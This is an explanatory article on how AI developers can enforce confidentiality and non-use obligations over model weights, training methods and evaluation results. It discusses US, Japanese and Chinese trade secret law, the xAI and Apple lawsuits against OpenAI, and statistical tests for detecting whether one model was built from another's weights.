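# Enforcing confidentiality and non-use obligations over AI model weights and training methods

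## What the obligations require and why a breach is hard to see

AI companies often have to share their secrets. A developer gives its model to a cloud provider to run, its unreleased test scores to an outside evaluator, and its training code to every new engineer. Each recipient takes on obligations, usually in a contract, and these tend to be of two kinds. A confidentiality obligation is a duty not to reveal the information to others, and a non-use obligation is a duty to use it only for an agreed purpose, even if nobody else ever learns it. To enforce either duty, the secret's owner has to find out whether the recipient complied. That is unusually hard with AI because the best evidence of a breach is in the recipient's models and training runs, which are normally secret too.

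Suppose company A has trained a strong language model and lets company B, which runs data centres, host it. B receives a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and agrees to use them only to serve A's customers. B also has a research group. Eighteen months later, B releases its own model, which is far better than any it had made before. A suspects that B's researchers started from A's weights, or studied A's software and learned some of A's training methods. B credits the improvement to its researchers' skill. Outsiders see that the two models answer questions about equally well, which is consistent with both explanations.

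Arrangements like this are common, and several of the largest firms in the industry are in company B's commercial position. Amazon's Bedrock service gives its cloud customers access to other companies' models. Amazon copies each provider's software for running and training the model into accounts that Amazon operates and the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. Anthropic, which sells its Claude models this way, described its cloud partners in its 2026 stock market filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* put those partners' share of Anthropic's revenue at 48% in the first half of the year. Microsoft, another such partner, has been replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models in products such as Excel and Outlook with its in-house MAI family, according to The Decoder's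 *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*. Neither article alleges misuse, and The Decoder cites benchmarks that put MAI well behind the models it replaces.

### Two duties, and how to break one without the other

Most of the secrets are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context*, on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, says that the weights of leading models and the methods behind them "comfortably satisfy" the US definition. Misappropriation is the wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use of such a secret. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) treats breach of a duty not to disclose and breach of a duty to limit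 use as separate grounds of unlawfulness. The U.S. Code's *Title 18* also distinguishes a duty to keep information secret from a duty to limit its use.

B could break only the confidentiality obligation if one of its technicians posted A's weights on a file-sharing site and its researchers never used them. It could also break only the non-use obligation, for example if a research manager found A's training settings in the delivered software and applied them to B's next model without disclosing them outside the company. Some uses are even harder to detect. If B reads in A's notes that an expensive approach failed and therefore never tries it, B saves months of work, but its product contains nothing copied from A.

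A duty to limit use can exist even where there is no secret. Many companies publish their weights, and Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that some of the licences restrict using the published model or its outputs to train a competing one. Anyone who ignores such a term breaches the licence, but trade secret law is of little help to the owner because the weights are public.

Both duties also leave much conduct unrestricted. Under the U.S. Code, "improper means" of acquiring a secret do not include reverse engineering or independent derivation, though a contract can prohibit reverse engineering. If B's researchers reach A's recipe through their own experiments, B has done nothing wrong, so a match between the two methods does little to prove a breach.

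Disclosure may be discovered because the leaked file or number has to appear somewhere outside the recipient, whereas use can stay inside the recipient indefinitely. Most of the difficulty of enforcement therefore comes from the non-use obligation.

### What companies hide, and why

Model weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND's 2024 work on protecting weights describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A thief, or a host that breaks its obligations, can also fine-tune the weights (train them a little further for a new purpose) without paying for the original research.

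A training method includes how the developer chose and mixed the data, the code and settings it used, the order of the training stages, and what it rewarded the model for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), stresses how scattered this knowledge is. The same method may be recorded in code and internal documents and remembered by its developers, and some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation. According to the study, someone who obtains weights gets a finished model they can use at once, while someone who obtains a method gains an ability to build models that carries over from one generation to the next. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had learned the technique before its publication would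 have gained no model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Better methods also save a great deal of money. The study reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. This reduces the risk from an ordinary thief somewhat, but very little from a cloud company with its own research group. They also point out that access to weights can expose some of the techniques used to produce them, so even a host that receives only the model file can learn something about the method.

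Evaluation results are a model's scores on tests, including the scores of unreleased models and failed experiments. A rival can learn from them which changes worked, how far along the owner is, and sometimes where a model's safeguards fail. The test questions are often secret as well. A held-out set is test material kept from a developer so that its models cannot be trained on it. The set loses its value once a developer trains on it, and this worry is central to the dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

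Companies keep model weights and training methods secret partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly. As a guide on Mondaq explains, copyright does not cover training methods or model architecture. A patent application normally becomes public within 18 months, and US examiners and courts have often treated AI techniques as unpatentable abstract ideas. Trade secret protection needs no registration and has no fixed term, but it ends when the secret becomes public.

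### Who receives the secrets

Employees receive the most material, and they take what they remember with them when they change jobs. Licensees receive material to build on it. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI treats confidential research methods separately from weights and code. A host such as Amazon gets narrower rights. Mondaq's *Where Dependence Sits* notes that Anthropic has not given Amazon rights comparable to Microsoft's, and describes Amazon as a distributor and infrastructure provider. This difference affects enforcement because a host has hardly any legitimate reason to study the model, which makes study itself suspicious. A licensee may study the model freely for some purposes but not others, so the same act can be allowed or forbidden depending on why the engineer did it.

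Data suppliers are easy to overlook. A firm that writes practice problems or rates answers for a developer sees what the developer orders, in what amounts and with what grading instructions. From this it can work out roughly what the data mixture and reward design are, and it may also work for the developer's rivals. Evaluators, who test models on behalf of the developer or the public, often see models before release. The developer may also see the evaluator's questions, so each may hold the other's secrets.

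Courts and regulators receive secrets too. US law, as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, protects individuals from liability when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, or in a court filing made under seal. The owner's worry in these cases is a leak, because a judge will not use the secret to train a language model. With a licensee, a host or a departing employee, the owner worries more that they will use the secret.

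### Double secrecy

A would expose its own secrets if it took the obvious step of comparing its recipe with B's. Publishing the recipe would end its secrecy, and showing it to B in private would give B whatever B did not already have. B has a similar problem. It could clear itself by opening its training code, data and logs, but that would reveal its secrets to a competitor, including those that have nothing to do with A.

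The same problem affects tests that look purely technical. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting a derivative of an owner's model by measuring the probability the suspect model assigns to the owner's training texts. To run this test through B's public service, A would have to send B a sample of those texts. An older approach, which the paper also discusses, compares the suspect model's performance on the owner's training data with its performance on a small held-out set. It works only while the held-out set stays private, because a recipient who has the set can train on it and erase the difference. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) need the weights of both models, and B will not show its weights.

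### What misuse leaves behind

In an ordinary trade secret case, the evidence is often visible. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* gives the example of an employee who takes a customer list to a competitor, which is calling the same customers six months later. A publicly released model shows few such signs, and how many it shows depends heavily on which secret the recipient misused.

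| What the recipient misused | What it tends to leave behind | What can hide or imitate the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, copied and then altered | Numerical similarity between the two weight files, far above chance | Deliberate scrambling defeats some tests; two models with a common public ancestor also look related |
| Outputs, used to train another model | Similar answers, but no inherited weights | Independent models trained on similar data can also answer alike |
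| Restricted text or test questions | Unusually high probability for the exact wording | Later training weakens the trace; the text may have been public elsewhere |
| Training method | Often nothing in the model; perhaps something in code, documents and messages | Rivals can discover the same method independently |
| Evaluation results | Nothing in the model; at most a change of plan | The recipient may have changed plan for other reasons |

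A statistical test can detect copied weights and still miss copied behaviour. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a lineage test, which checks whether one model was built from another's weights. They tried it on small models whose history they knew. Models that they had fine-tuned, compressed or pruned from an original scored high against it. Models trained separately scored near zero, and so did distilled models, which are trained from fresh weights on the original's outputs. A clean lineage test would therefore not rule out a clear breach by B. B could have broken its promise to use the weights only for A's customers by running A's model, collecting its answers and training a new model on them, and B's weight file would carry no sign of descent.

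Misuse of training methods is harder to detect than misuse of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe some insights as virtually invisible from outside, such as a subtle training trick that "leaves no obvious signature". Others are easy to notice in the finished product and copy, and a rival who copies one that way has probably not used a secret. Even complete access to B's model might not help much. The Mondaq analysis of the black box problem notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have conceded that their companies do not fully understand how their models work. If a developer cannot say which of its methods produced which ability, an outsider is unlikely to find a borrowed method by examining the model. Any evidence will be in the records of how B built it.

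### P-values and false positives

When a trace does exist, it is statistical. A p-value usually expresses the strength of the evidence, giving the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the suspected connection did not exist.

Suppose A is about to lend B a confidential document. A first writes two equally good versions of twenty of its sentences and tosses a coin for each to decide which version goes in. Later, A checks which version of each sentence B's model assigns a higher probability. If the model never trained on the document, each of these has a 50% chance of matching the version A used, so the number of matches will be distributed like the number of heads in twenty coin tosses, with an average of ten. Fifteen or more matches would occur by chance about 2% of the time (a p-value of 0.02), and eighteen or more about once in 5,000 tries.

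A false positive is a result that points to a connection where there is none. If A accuses every company whose model scores fifteen or more, it will wrongly accuse about 2% of the innocent companies it tests. If A tests a thousand models and only one trained on the document, about 21 innocent models will reach that score, and the guilty one may also reach it. So a p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 98% chance of guilt. How far to trust it depends on how many models A tested and whether A had other grounds for suspicion. Eleven matches would not clear B either, because the document may have gone through training only once, early on, and had too small an effect for a test of twenty sentences to detect.

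The coin makes the calculation exact. Kuditipudi and colleagues get the same benefit from the random order in which a developer shuffled its training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to text from late in training, and an unrelated model's probabilities can track that order only by luck. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models, and all but six gave p-values of about one in a hundred million or smaller. Comparing models' answers for similarity has no such random element. In their experiments, independently trained models with similar training data sometimes behaved more like each other than real derivatives behaved like their originals, so the false positive rate of a verdict based on resemblance alone is unknown.

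Under the "no connection" assumption, Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even when both trained on the same data or one is a distillation of the other. A tiny p-value in their test is strong evidence of shared weights but no evidence about methods. It also does not show a breach, since A and B may both have started from the same public model.

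### Having the secret, using it, and showing that one did not

A dispute between A and B combines three questions that need different evidence. One is whether B had the secret, which can be shown by deliveries, download records, emails and meeting attendance. In the hosting case, nobody disputes that B had the weights, because B received them under the contract. Whether B had A's training method is less clear. B's hosting staff may have seen parts of it while the research group saw none, in which case the answer depends on how well B kept the two groups apart.

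Proving that B used the secret requires showing that it influenced B's work. Possession makes that possible but doesn't prove it. xAI's failed suit against OpenAI ended before the court had to consider how to prove use inside a model of this kind. Evidence of use can come from the traces in the table or, where there are none, from B's development history, such as which experiments led to the design and when.

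Whether B can show that it did not use the secret is the hardest of the three questions. B may want an answer as badly as A does, since an honest company under suspicion can lose customers and partners. While A needs only one good piece of evidence, B has to rule out every route by which it could have used the secret, so it must account for the final training run, the smaller experiments that shaped it, the origin of the data, and what its researchers had read or heard. A clean lineage test would remove one item from that list, but most of the others are facts about B's own training method, so B would have to disclose more of its own secrets to give a more complete answer.

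## What a claimant must prove in court

If A sued B in the United States, it would probably bring two claims, one for misappropriation under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and one for breach of their contract. To win either at trial, A must show that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. Before then, B can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit and sets out what A thinks B did. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make wrongdoing plausible rather than merely possible. A can usually count on discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and make its employees available for questioning, only if the case survives this stage. Most evidence of what B did is in B's own records, so A needs some evidence of misuse before a court will help it look for more.

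### Trade secret claims and contract claims

Under the Act, as OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) summarises it, A must show that it owned a trade secret and took reasonable steps to protect it, and that B misappropriated it. The defendant's state of mind also matters, because a company that hears a secret from a rival's employee is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the employee had no right to pass it on. This requirement is less of a problem for A because B signed a contract that limited what it could do with the weights.

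A also has to specify the secret. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, notes in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that courts increasingly expect owners to identify it with "sufficient particularity". "Our reinforcement learning techniques" would probably be too vague, but a precise description of a training recipe reveals much of the recipe. Courts can seal the document and restrict it to outside lawyers, but A still has to disclose its secret in writing to its competitor's legal team.

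Claimants who keep weights behind strict access controls can easily meet the requirement of reasonable protection, but one careless disclosure can still make them fail it. In Trinidad v. OpenAI, decided on 5 January 2026, a woman without a lawyer alleged that OpenAI had built AI "frameworks" into its products that she had developed while using its public AI tool. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim. Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim* explains that she had shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the tool's outputs, but that did not make them secret. A developer runs the same risk if one of its engineers pastes training code into a personal chatbot account. The court did not consider business accounts with negotiated confidentiality terms, and its ruling does not bind other courts.

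For a contract claim, the claimant must prove that there was a valid agreement, that the claimant kept its own side of it, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused the claimant a loss.

| | Trade secret claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Only what is secret, valuable because secret, and reasonably protected | Whatever the contract defines as confidential, usually with exceptions for public or independently developed material |
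| Possible defendants | Anyone who misappropriated the secret, including strangers | The parties to the contract |
| Defendant's knowledge | It must have known, or had reason to know, of the wrong | Usually irrelevant |
| Remedies | Injunction and damages, with up to twice the damages on top for wilful and malicious conduct | Usually compensation for provable loss; sometimes an injunction |

A's simplest claim against B is therefore breach of contract, but that claim would not help against a company that never signed a contract with A. xAI's confidentiality agreements were with its own engineers, so it had to rely on trade secret law against OpenAI. If A alleges that B used the weights or methods for a forbidden purpose, A has to prove that use whether it sues for breach of contract or trade secret misappropriation.

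### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued OpenAI in September 2025, a month after suing one of its own former engineers, Xuechen Li. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. According to xAI, Li had uploaded its entire source code base to a personal cloud account, and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to a personal device. Both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, describes a dispute over one message, "nw!", which the recruiter sent four hours after Li downloaded the code. xAI read it as "no way!" and OpenAI as "no worries".

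Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to amend it. She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of the individuals, but it had sued only OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to take files, or that the recruits used them once they arrived. Lin reasoned that if hiring such people were enough, a company could become liable whenever a new employee turned out to have improperly taken files from a previous job.

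Employers can be responsible for what their staff do in the course of their work, so the claim depended largely on what each recruit had done at OpenAI. Fraiture said he had deleted the files before he started. A finance executive knew a lot about xAI's data centres and had answered the company's questions with obscenities, but Lin held that hostility towards a former employer does not show use. Two others had kept work chats on personal devices. Another had tried and failed to open an xAI document, and two had only changed jobs.

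Li never worked at OpenAI. In its separate suit against him, xAI had obtained a temporary order barring him from any role there until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This protected xAI's code but left no basis for inferring that Li had used it for OpenAI. Tishler warns that early success against an individual can undermine a later claim against a company. xAI probably still made the right choice, because if the code was as valuable as xAI said, keeping it from a rival was worth more than a stronger claim for damages.

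xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because a claimant should investigate before it sues, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li had allegedly given to OpenAI engineers while applying for the job. OpenAI had already denied that it took place. According to xAI, Li's slides covered its training recipes, the problems it had met in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour), and which methods had given the best results. The case was now about training methods.

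Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She found that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and that xAI had no facts to show OpenAI had asked for anything proprietary. She also found it unclear whether the interviewers should have realised they were hearing trade secrets. The first slide was labelled "confidential material", but xAI did not allege that Li had displayed the slides, and it had not filed a copy with the court. If he did display them, the interviewers might have thought the label referred to his promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process confidential, or that the contents were sensitive company information but not trade secrets. A claimant must allege facts that tend to rule out any obvious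 innocent explanation.

Lin contrasted this with a case in which the defendant had allegedly received a report marked "confidential" and bearing the name of the biotechnology company Genentech, along with an instruction not to show it to others. As a simple precaution, owners can put their name on every sensitive document. Li's silence in the other lawsuit did not help xAI either. He had invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination when asked whether he shared secrets with OpenAI. Lin held that even if a court inferred from this that he had shared them, the inference would not show what OpenAI knew.

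Lin also gave a broader reason for dismissal. Even if OpenAI's engineers had known exactly what they were hearing, xAI alleged only that they had listened, and Lin read "acquisition" in the Act as requiring active conduct. Otherwise, she wrote, the law would come close to imposing liability for mere possession. xAI relied on an appeal court decision that defined acquiring a secret as coming into possession of it, but Lin thought the decision left open whether passive receipt counts. xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. Even if Lin's reading stands, a company that passively hears a secret can still be liable for using it, because knowingly using a secret without consent is a separate wrong.

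OpenAI tried to recover $1,041,859.90 of its legal costs, which the Act allows when a claim was made in bad faith. Under the test used in California, the claim must have been objectively baseless and the claimant must have had an improper motive. xAI answered that it had sued on evidence that employees took its information (Clough, 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*). On 30 September the court refused the request, finding that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not objectively baseless (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). The ruling offers some reassurance to owners who can show that files left the company but not where they went.

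### Apple's complaint

Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026. The alleged secrets concern hardware, including batteries and metal finishing, and OpenAI denies taking them. According to a comparison of the two complaints on Mondaq, Apple alleged deliberate conduct where xAI had described ordinary recruitment. Apple says that Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept his company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who now runs OpenAI's hardware work, asked candidates about unreleased products by their internal codenames and told them to bring "actual parts" to interviews.

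Apple also alleged facts to show knowledge and use. Tan and his colleagues allegedly gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on departing staff, which would make it hard to claim they didn't know their obligations. OpenAI or its hardware company, io Products, allegedly got one of Apple's suppliers to use Apple's metal-finishing technique by misleading the supplier about permission. Apple also brought contract claims, but only against Liu and Tan, who had signed its agreements.

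Apple has already got much further with its complaint than xAI did. In October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. According to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI*, the undertaking covers forensic copies of 14 employees' devices and the court can punish a breach, though OpenAI has admitted no liability.

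Davila saw a real danger that evidence would be destroyed, so he ordered some discovery early. *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) lists what OpenAI had to produce, including its guides for interviewing Apple candidates and presentations summarising those interviews. He refused early access to OpenAI's research records on metal finishes, power management and batteries, which Apple will have to seek in ordinary discovery. He also found Apple's catch-all term "Apple Originated Information" too vague. A later order gave Apple the logs of Liu's work with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l'esame di un Mac mini*. Such logs could matter even more in a dispute over training methods, because an engineer who asks a coding assistant to adapt a former employer's training script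 leaves a dated record of the request.

In *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*, Clough (2026) reported on 1 December that Apple alleges early discovery uncovered 481 stolen trade secrets. On 27 November, OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's device secrets through an engineer who worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. Apple denies this, and the court has not found that either company took or used the other's secrets, according to Libnanews' *Industrial secrets*. Soha's *OpenAI kiện ngược Apple, tố ép nhà cung cấp* gives the expected trial date as 19 July 2027.

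Once OpenAI sells a device, Apple can buy one, take it apart and examine the battery and the metal. A model developer that accuses another developer of copying its training method can't do the same, because nothing comparable is on sale.

### How courts infer use

Defendants rarely admit to using a secret, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. The less likely a coincidence would have been without copying, the stronger it is as evidence. The coin-toss test described earlier relies on the same logic.

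In WeRide v. Huang (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying source code for a rival, AllRide. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of the two left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently that quickly. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, where WeRide's code required it, while most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The court granted a preliminary injunction on this evidence, even though WeRide had not been able to compare the two companies' code.

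The argument from speed depends on a reliable estimate of how long development would take without the claimant's secrets, which is hard to give for AI. Companies often release models with new abilities, and a sudden improvement may come from a published paper, a larger computing budget or a good hire. In the hosting example, B's much better model appeared eighteen months after it received A's weights, and an expert could hardly say that B couldn't have developed it independently in that time. If B had had no research group and released a leading model after ten weeks, A would have a real argument, though the speed might be better evidence of copied weights than of a borrowed method.

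Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared good solutions, because two teams often reach the same good solution independently but seldom make the same arbitrary error. In Autodesk v. ZWCAD (2015), the court let a claim proceed because the defendant's software allegedly showed the same "idiosyncrasies and bugs" as Autodesk's. A language model can have recognisable quirks too, but they may come from public text or from another model's answers. An error in the training code is less ambiguous but harder to see. If A's data-cleaning script accidentally discarded every document longer than some unusual number of characters, and B's script did the same, that would be strong evidence of copying, but A could not see it until B handed over its code.

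A defendant's patent applications can also be evidence. In 3D Systems v. Wynne (2022), the claimant relied partly on the defendant's later filings in closely related technical areas. This works only against a defendant willing to publish, and a company that wants to keep a training method secret has little reason to apply for a patent, particularly if it took the method from someone else.

A Texas case about autonomous trucks shows how a defendant can answer such evidence. CreateAI accused Bot Auto, a company founded by its former chief executive, of using its methods for labelling road data. Both companies used "red" and "green" classifications. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) explains that CreateAI designed its labels for several older neural networks that needed a lot of human annotation, while Bot Auto trained a single transformer, a newer design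 that needed far less. The appeal court concluded in September 2026 that a shared high-level category did not show use of CreateAI's much more detailed scheme, which had little value for Bot Auto's system. The appeal concerned a temporary injunction and a preliminary record, and the court also relied on other grounds. But Bot Auto's answer depended on explaining how its own system worked, which B is reluctant to do.

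Evidence that a defendant copied a training method is likely to be in its development records. Teams normally try many settings in small experiments before choosing one for an expensive run. If the defendant's researchers adopted the claimant's exact and rather unusual settings shortly after reading its files, without testing any alternatives, a court could reasonably infer that they had copied them. Earlier experiments leading step by step to the same settings would suggest independent development. The records would not show whether the defendant used the claimant's failed experiments to decide what not to try, since an experiment that was never run leaves no record.

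### Inevitable disclosure

Courts in some US states let a trade secret owner argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a sufficiently similar new job. For example, an engineer who spent three years tuning one lab's reward system can't forget it on joining a rival's equivalent team, so the court may restrict the new job before anyone has proved misuse. California rejects this doctrine, known as inevitable disclosure. In Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), a state appeal court reasoned that it would retroactively turn an ordinary employment agreement into a promise not to work for competitors. California law makes such promises void in nearly all employment contracts so that workers can move freely. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, an injunction may not bar someone from taking a job outright, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation,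 not merely on what the person knows.

The case for inevitable disclosure is stronger in AI than in many other industries. Some of the best ideas are short enough to remember, and a former employer may never find out that an engineer has used one at a new company. If use is nearly impossible to prove afterwards, restricting the engineer in advance may be the owner's only effective remedy. The owner would also not have to wait for harm that it could not then measure.

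California rejects this because it would burden every experienced engineer when only some might break their obligations. It would also be hard to separate a secret from the skill a person acquired while working on it. Apple benefited from this reasoning in Hooked Media v. Apple (2020), where a California appeal court held that an employee's use of his own knowledge for a new employer was not by itself misappropriation. *OpenAI Says Apple Uses Suits To Curb Employee Movement* (Weld, 2026) reports that OpenAI now accuses Apple of discouraging movement by encouraging staff to store work on personal devices and then suing them when they leave. In its counterclaims, OpenAI says that about 400 Apple employees have joined it, and that Apple sued two and sent warning letters to about 40. These figures come from one party, but they suggest that even under California's rules, a trade secret claim can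 worry far more people than the employees who are sued.

### Presumptions of use

Japan and China help owners in a different way, by sometimes making the defendant prove that it did not misuse the secret.

Article 5-2 of Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act applies to technical secrets such as production methods. If the owner proves that the defendant wrongfully acquired the method, and the defendant makes the kind of product that the method yields, the court presumes that the defendant used it unless the defendant proves otherwise. A 2023 amendment extended the presumption to some people who had lawful access, such as former employees and contractors, if they took or copied the material in breach of their duties. The Act treats computer programs as products, so the presumption could plausibly cover a method for training a model.

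China's rule is broader. Under its Anti-Unfair Competition Law, if an owner offers preliminary evidence that it protected its information and that someone infringed its rights, the defendant must prove that the information was not a trade secret. The defendant must prove that it did not infringe if the owner offers preliminary evidence of infringement and also shows either that the defendant had an opportunity to obtain the secret and used substantially the same information, or that the secret has been used or is at risk of being used. China introduced this rule in 2019 and kept it when it revised the law in 2025.

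The argument for a presumption is that the party with the records should have to produce them. B knows which experiments it ran and who opened A's files, while A can only guess. A company that expects to bear the burden also has a reason to keep good records. Under the American rule, poor documentation of the development process can protect a defendant, provided the defendant did not destroy evidence it had a duty to preserve.

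But B may be innocent and still unable to prove it. Its researchers may have reached the same method through conversations nobody recorded, and producing full records would reveal B's own secrets to A. Rivals could bring weak claims to obtain those secrets or to slow B down. The risk to an innocent developer grows when many laboratories work on the same problems and reach similar answers, because similarity is then weak evidence of copying. Japan's trigger also suits AI poorly. A particular chemical may suggest a particular manufacturing process, but almost every AI developer makes a language model, so a court can infer almost nothing about B's method from the fact that B has made one.

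Japan requires an owner to prove wrongful acquisition before a court presumes use, which removes much of the danger to innocent companies. That rule would have done little for xAI, because a presumption of use does not establish acquisition. xAI alleged that two engineers took files, but Lin found no allegation that OpenAI had acquired them. China's rule might have helped more, because an owner can show that the defendant had an opportunity to obtain the information instead of proving that it did. xAI would still have needed preliminary evidence of infringement, and evidence that OpenAI used substantially the same information or that there was a risk it would.

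In the hosting example, B's opportunity is beyond dispute. If B had copied the weights and a court ordered a comparison, A could establish similarity fairly easily. For a training method, A would first have to see B's method to show that the two were substantially the same, so the presumption would help A less than it would for weights, even though A needs more help. Earlier access to records may help A more than shifting the burden of proof, and a court can limit the exposure of B's secrets by supervising the inspection, as one did in Waymo v. Uber.

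## Testing whether one model was built from another's weights

If B built its model from A's weights, a statistical test could give A the evidence it needs to get a lawsuit past its first stage. Which test A can run depends on how much access it has to B's model. The most powerful tests compare the two sets of weights, but A would have to wait until B published its weights or a court made B show them to an expert. If B sells access to the model online, A can send it text and, on some services, see the probability that the model assigns to each word. Sometimes A will have only some text that it thinks B's model wrote. Researchers have developed tests for each situation, but the evidence is generally weaker when A has less access.

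Even public models often lack records of which model they were built from. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, does not require them to name the parent model. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing descent, reports that over 60% of models have no documented parentage.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that combine the layer's inputs using their own weights. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so which unit ends up with a given function is a matter of chance. If A trained the same model twice from different random weights, the unit that responds most to French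 verbs might be number 37 in one and number 9,204 in the other.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights without reordering the units, so unit 37 in a fine-tuned copy will usually still resemble unit 37 in the original more than it resembles any other unit. Zhu and colleagues' test uses this by pairing each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and measuring how closely the positions of the paired units agree. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so the p-value is exact. They repeat this for each layer and combine the results. The calculation assumes that A's training treated all the units in a layer alike, as standard methods do, but it requires no assumptions about B's training, so A would not have to rely on B's account of it.

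Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as the smallest Llama 2 model. The models in 69 of the pairs were related, and each of those pairs gave a p-value too small for the software to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

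To check for false positives, the researchers also trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four versions of the test at four points in training, and one of the sixteen p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Sharing a design and training data therefore does not trigger the test, which protects developers who did not copy another model's weights.

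A copier can defeat the simplest version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues designed another version for models in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights, as most current language models do. It matches units between the two models twice, once using the responses from each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one across 141 pairs of unrelated models and was almost zero for related pairs. It stayed very small even when the researchers replaced one of a model's layers of hidden units with one trained from scratch. This version can also compare models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller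 Llama 3.2 3B.

The lineage test by Thakur and Khoury avoids the shuffling problem with a little algebra. In modern language models, each block of layers adds a correction to its input and passes the sum on. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrix of weights leading out of a block's hidden units by the matrix leading into them:

M = W_out × W_in

Shuffling the units rearranges both matrices, and the rearrangements cancel out in the product. M also has a feature that appears in all trained models of this kind, related or not: part of it is a multiple of the identity matrix, which scales every input equally without mixing them. The researchers subtract that part:

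R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, d is the number of rows in M, and I is the identity matrix. The method then compares the remainders R from the two models block by block and averages the similarities. A score of 1 means the remainders match perfectly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Subtracting the common part reduced the spurious similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

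| Suspect model | Score against the original |
|---|---|
| Small test model, stored at lower precision | 0.999 |
| Small test model, fine-tuned | 0.980 |
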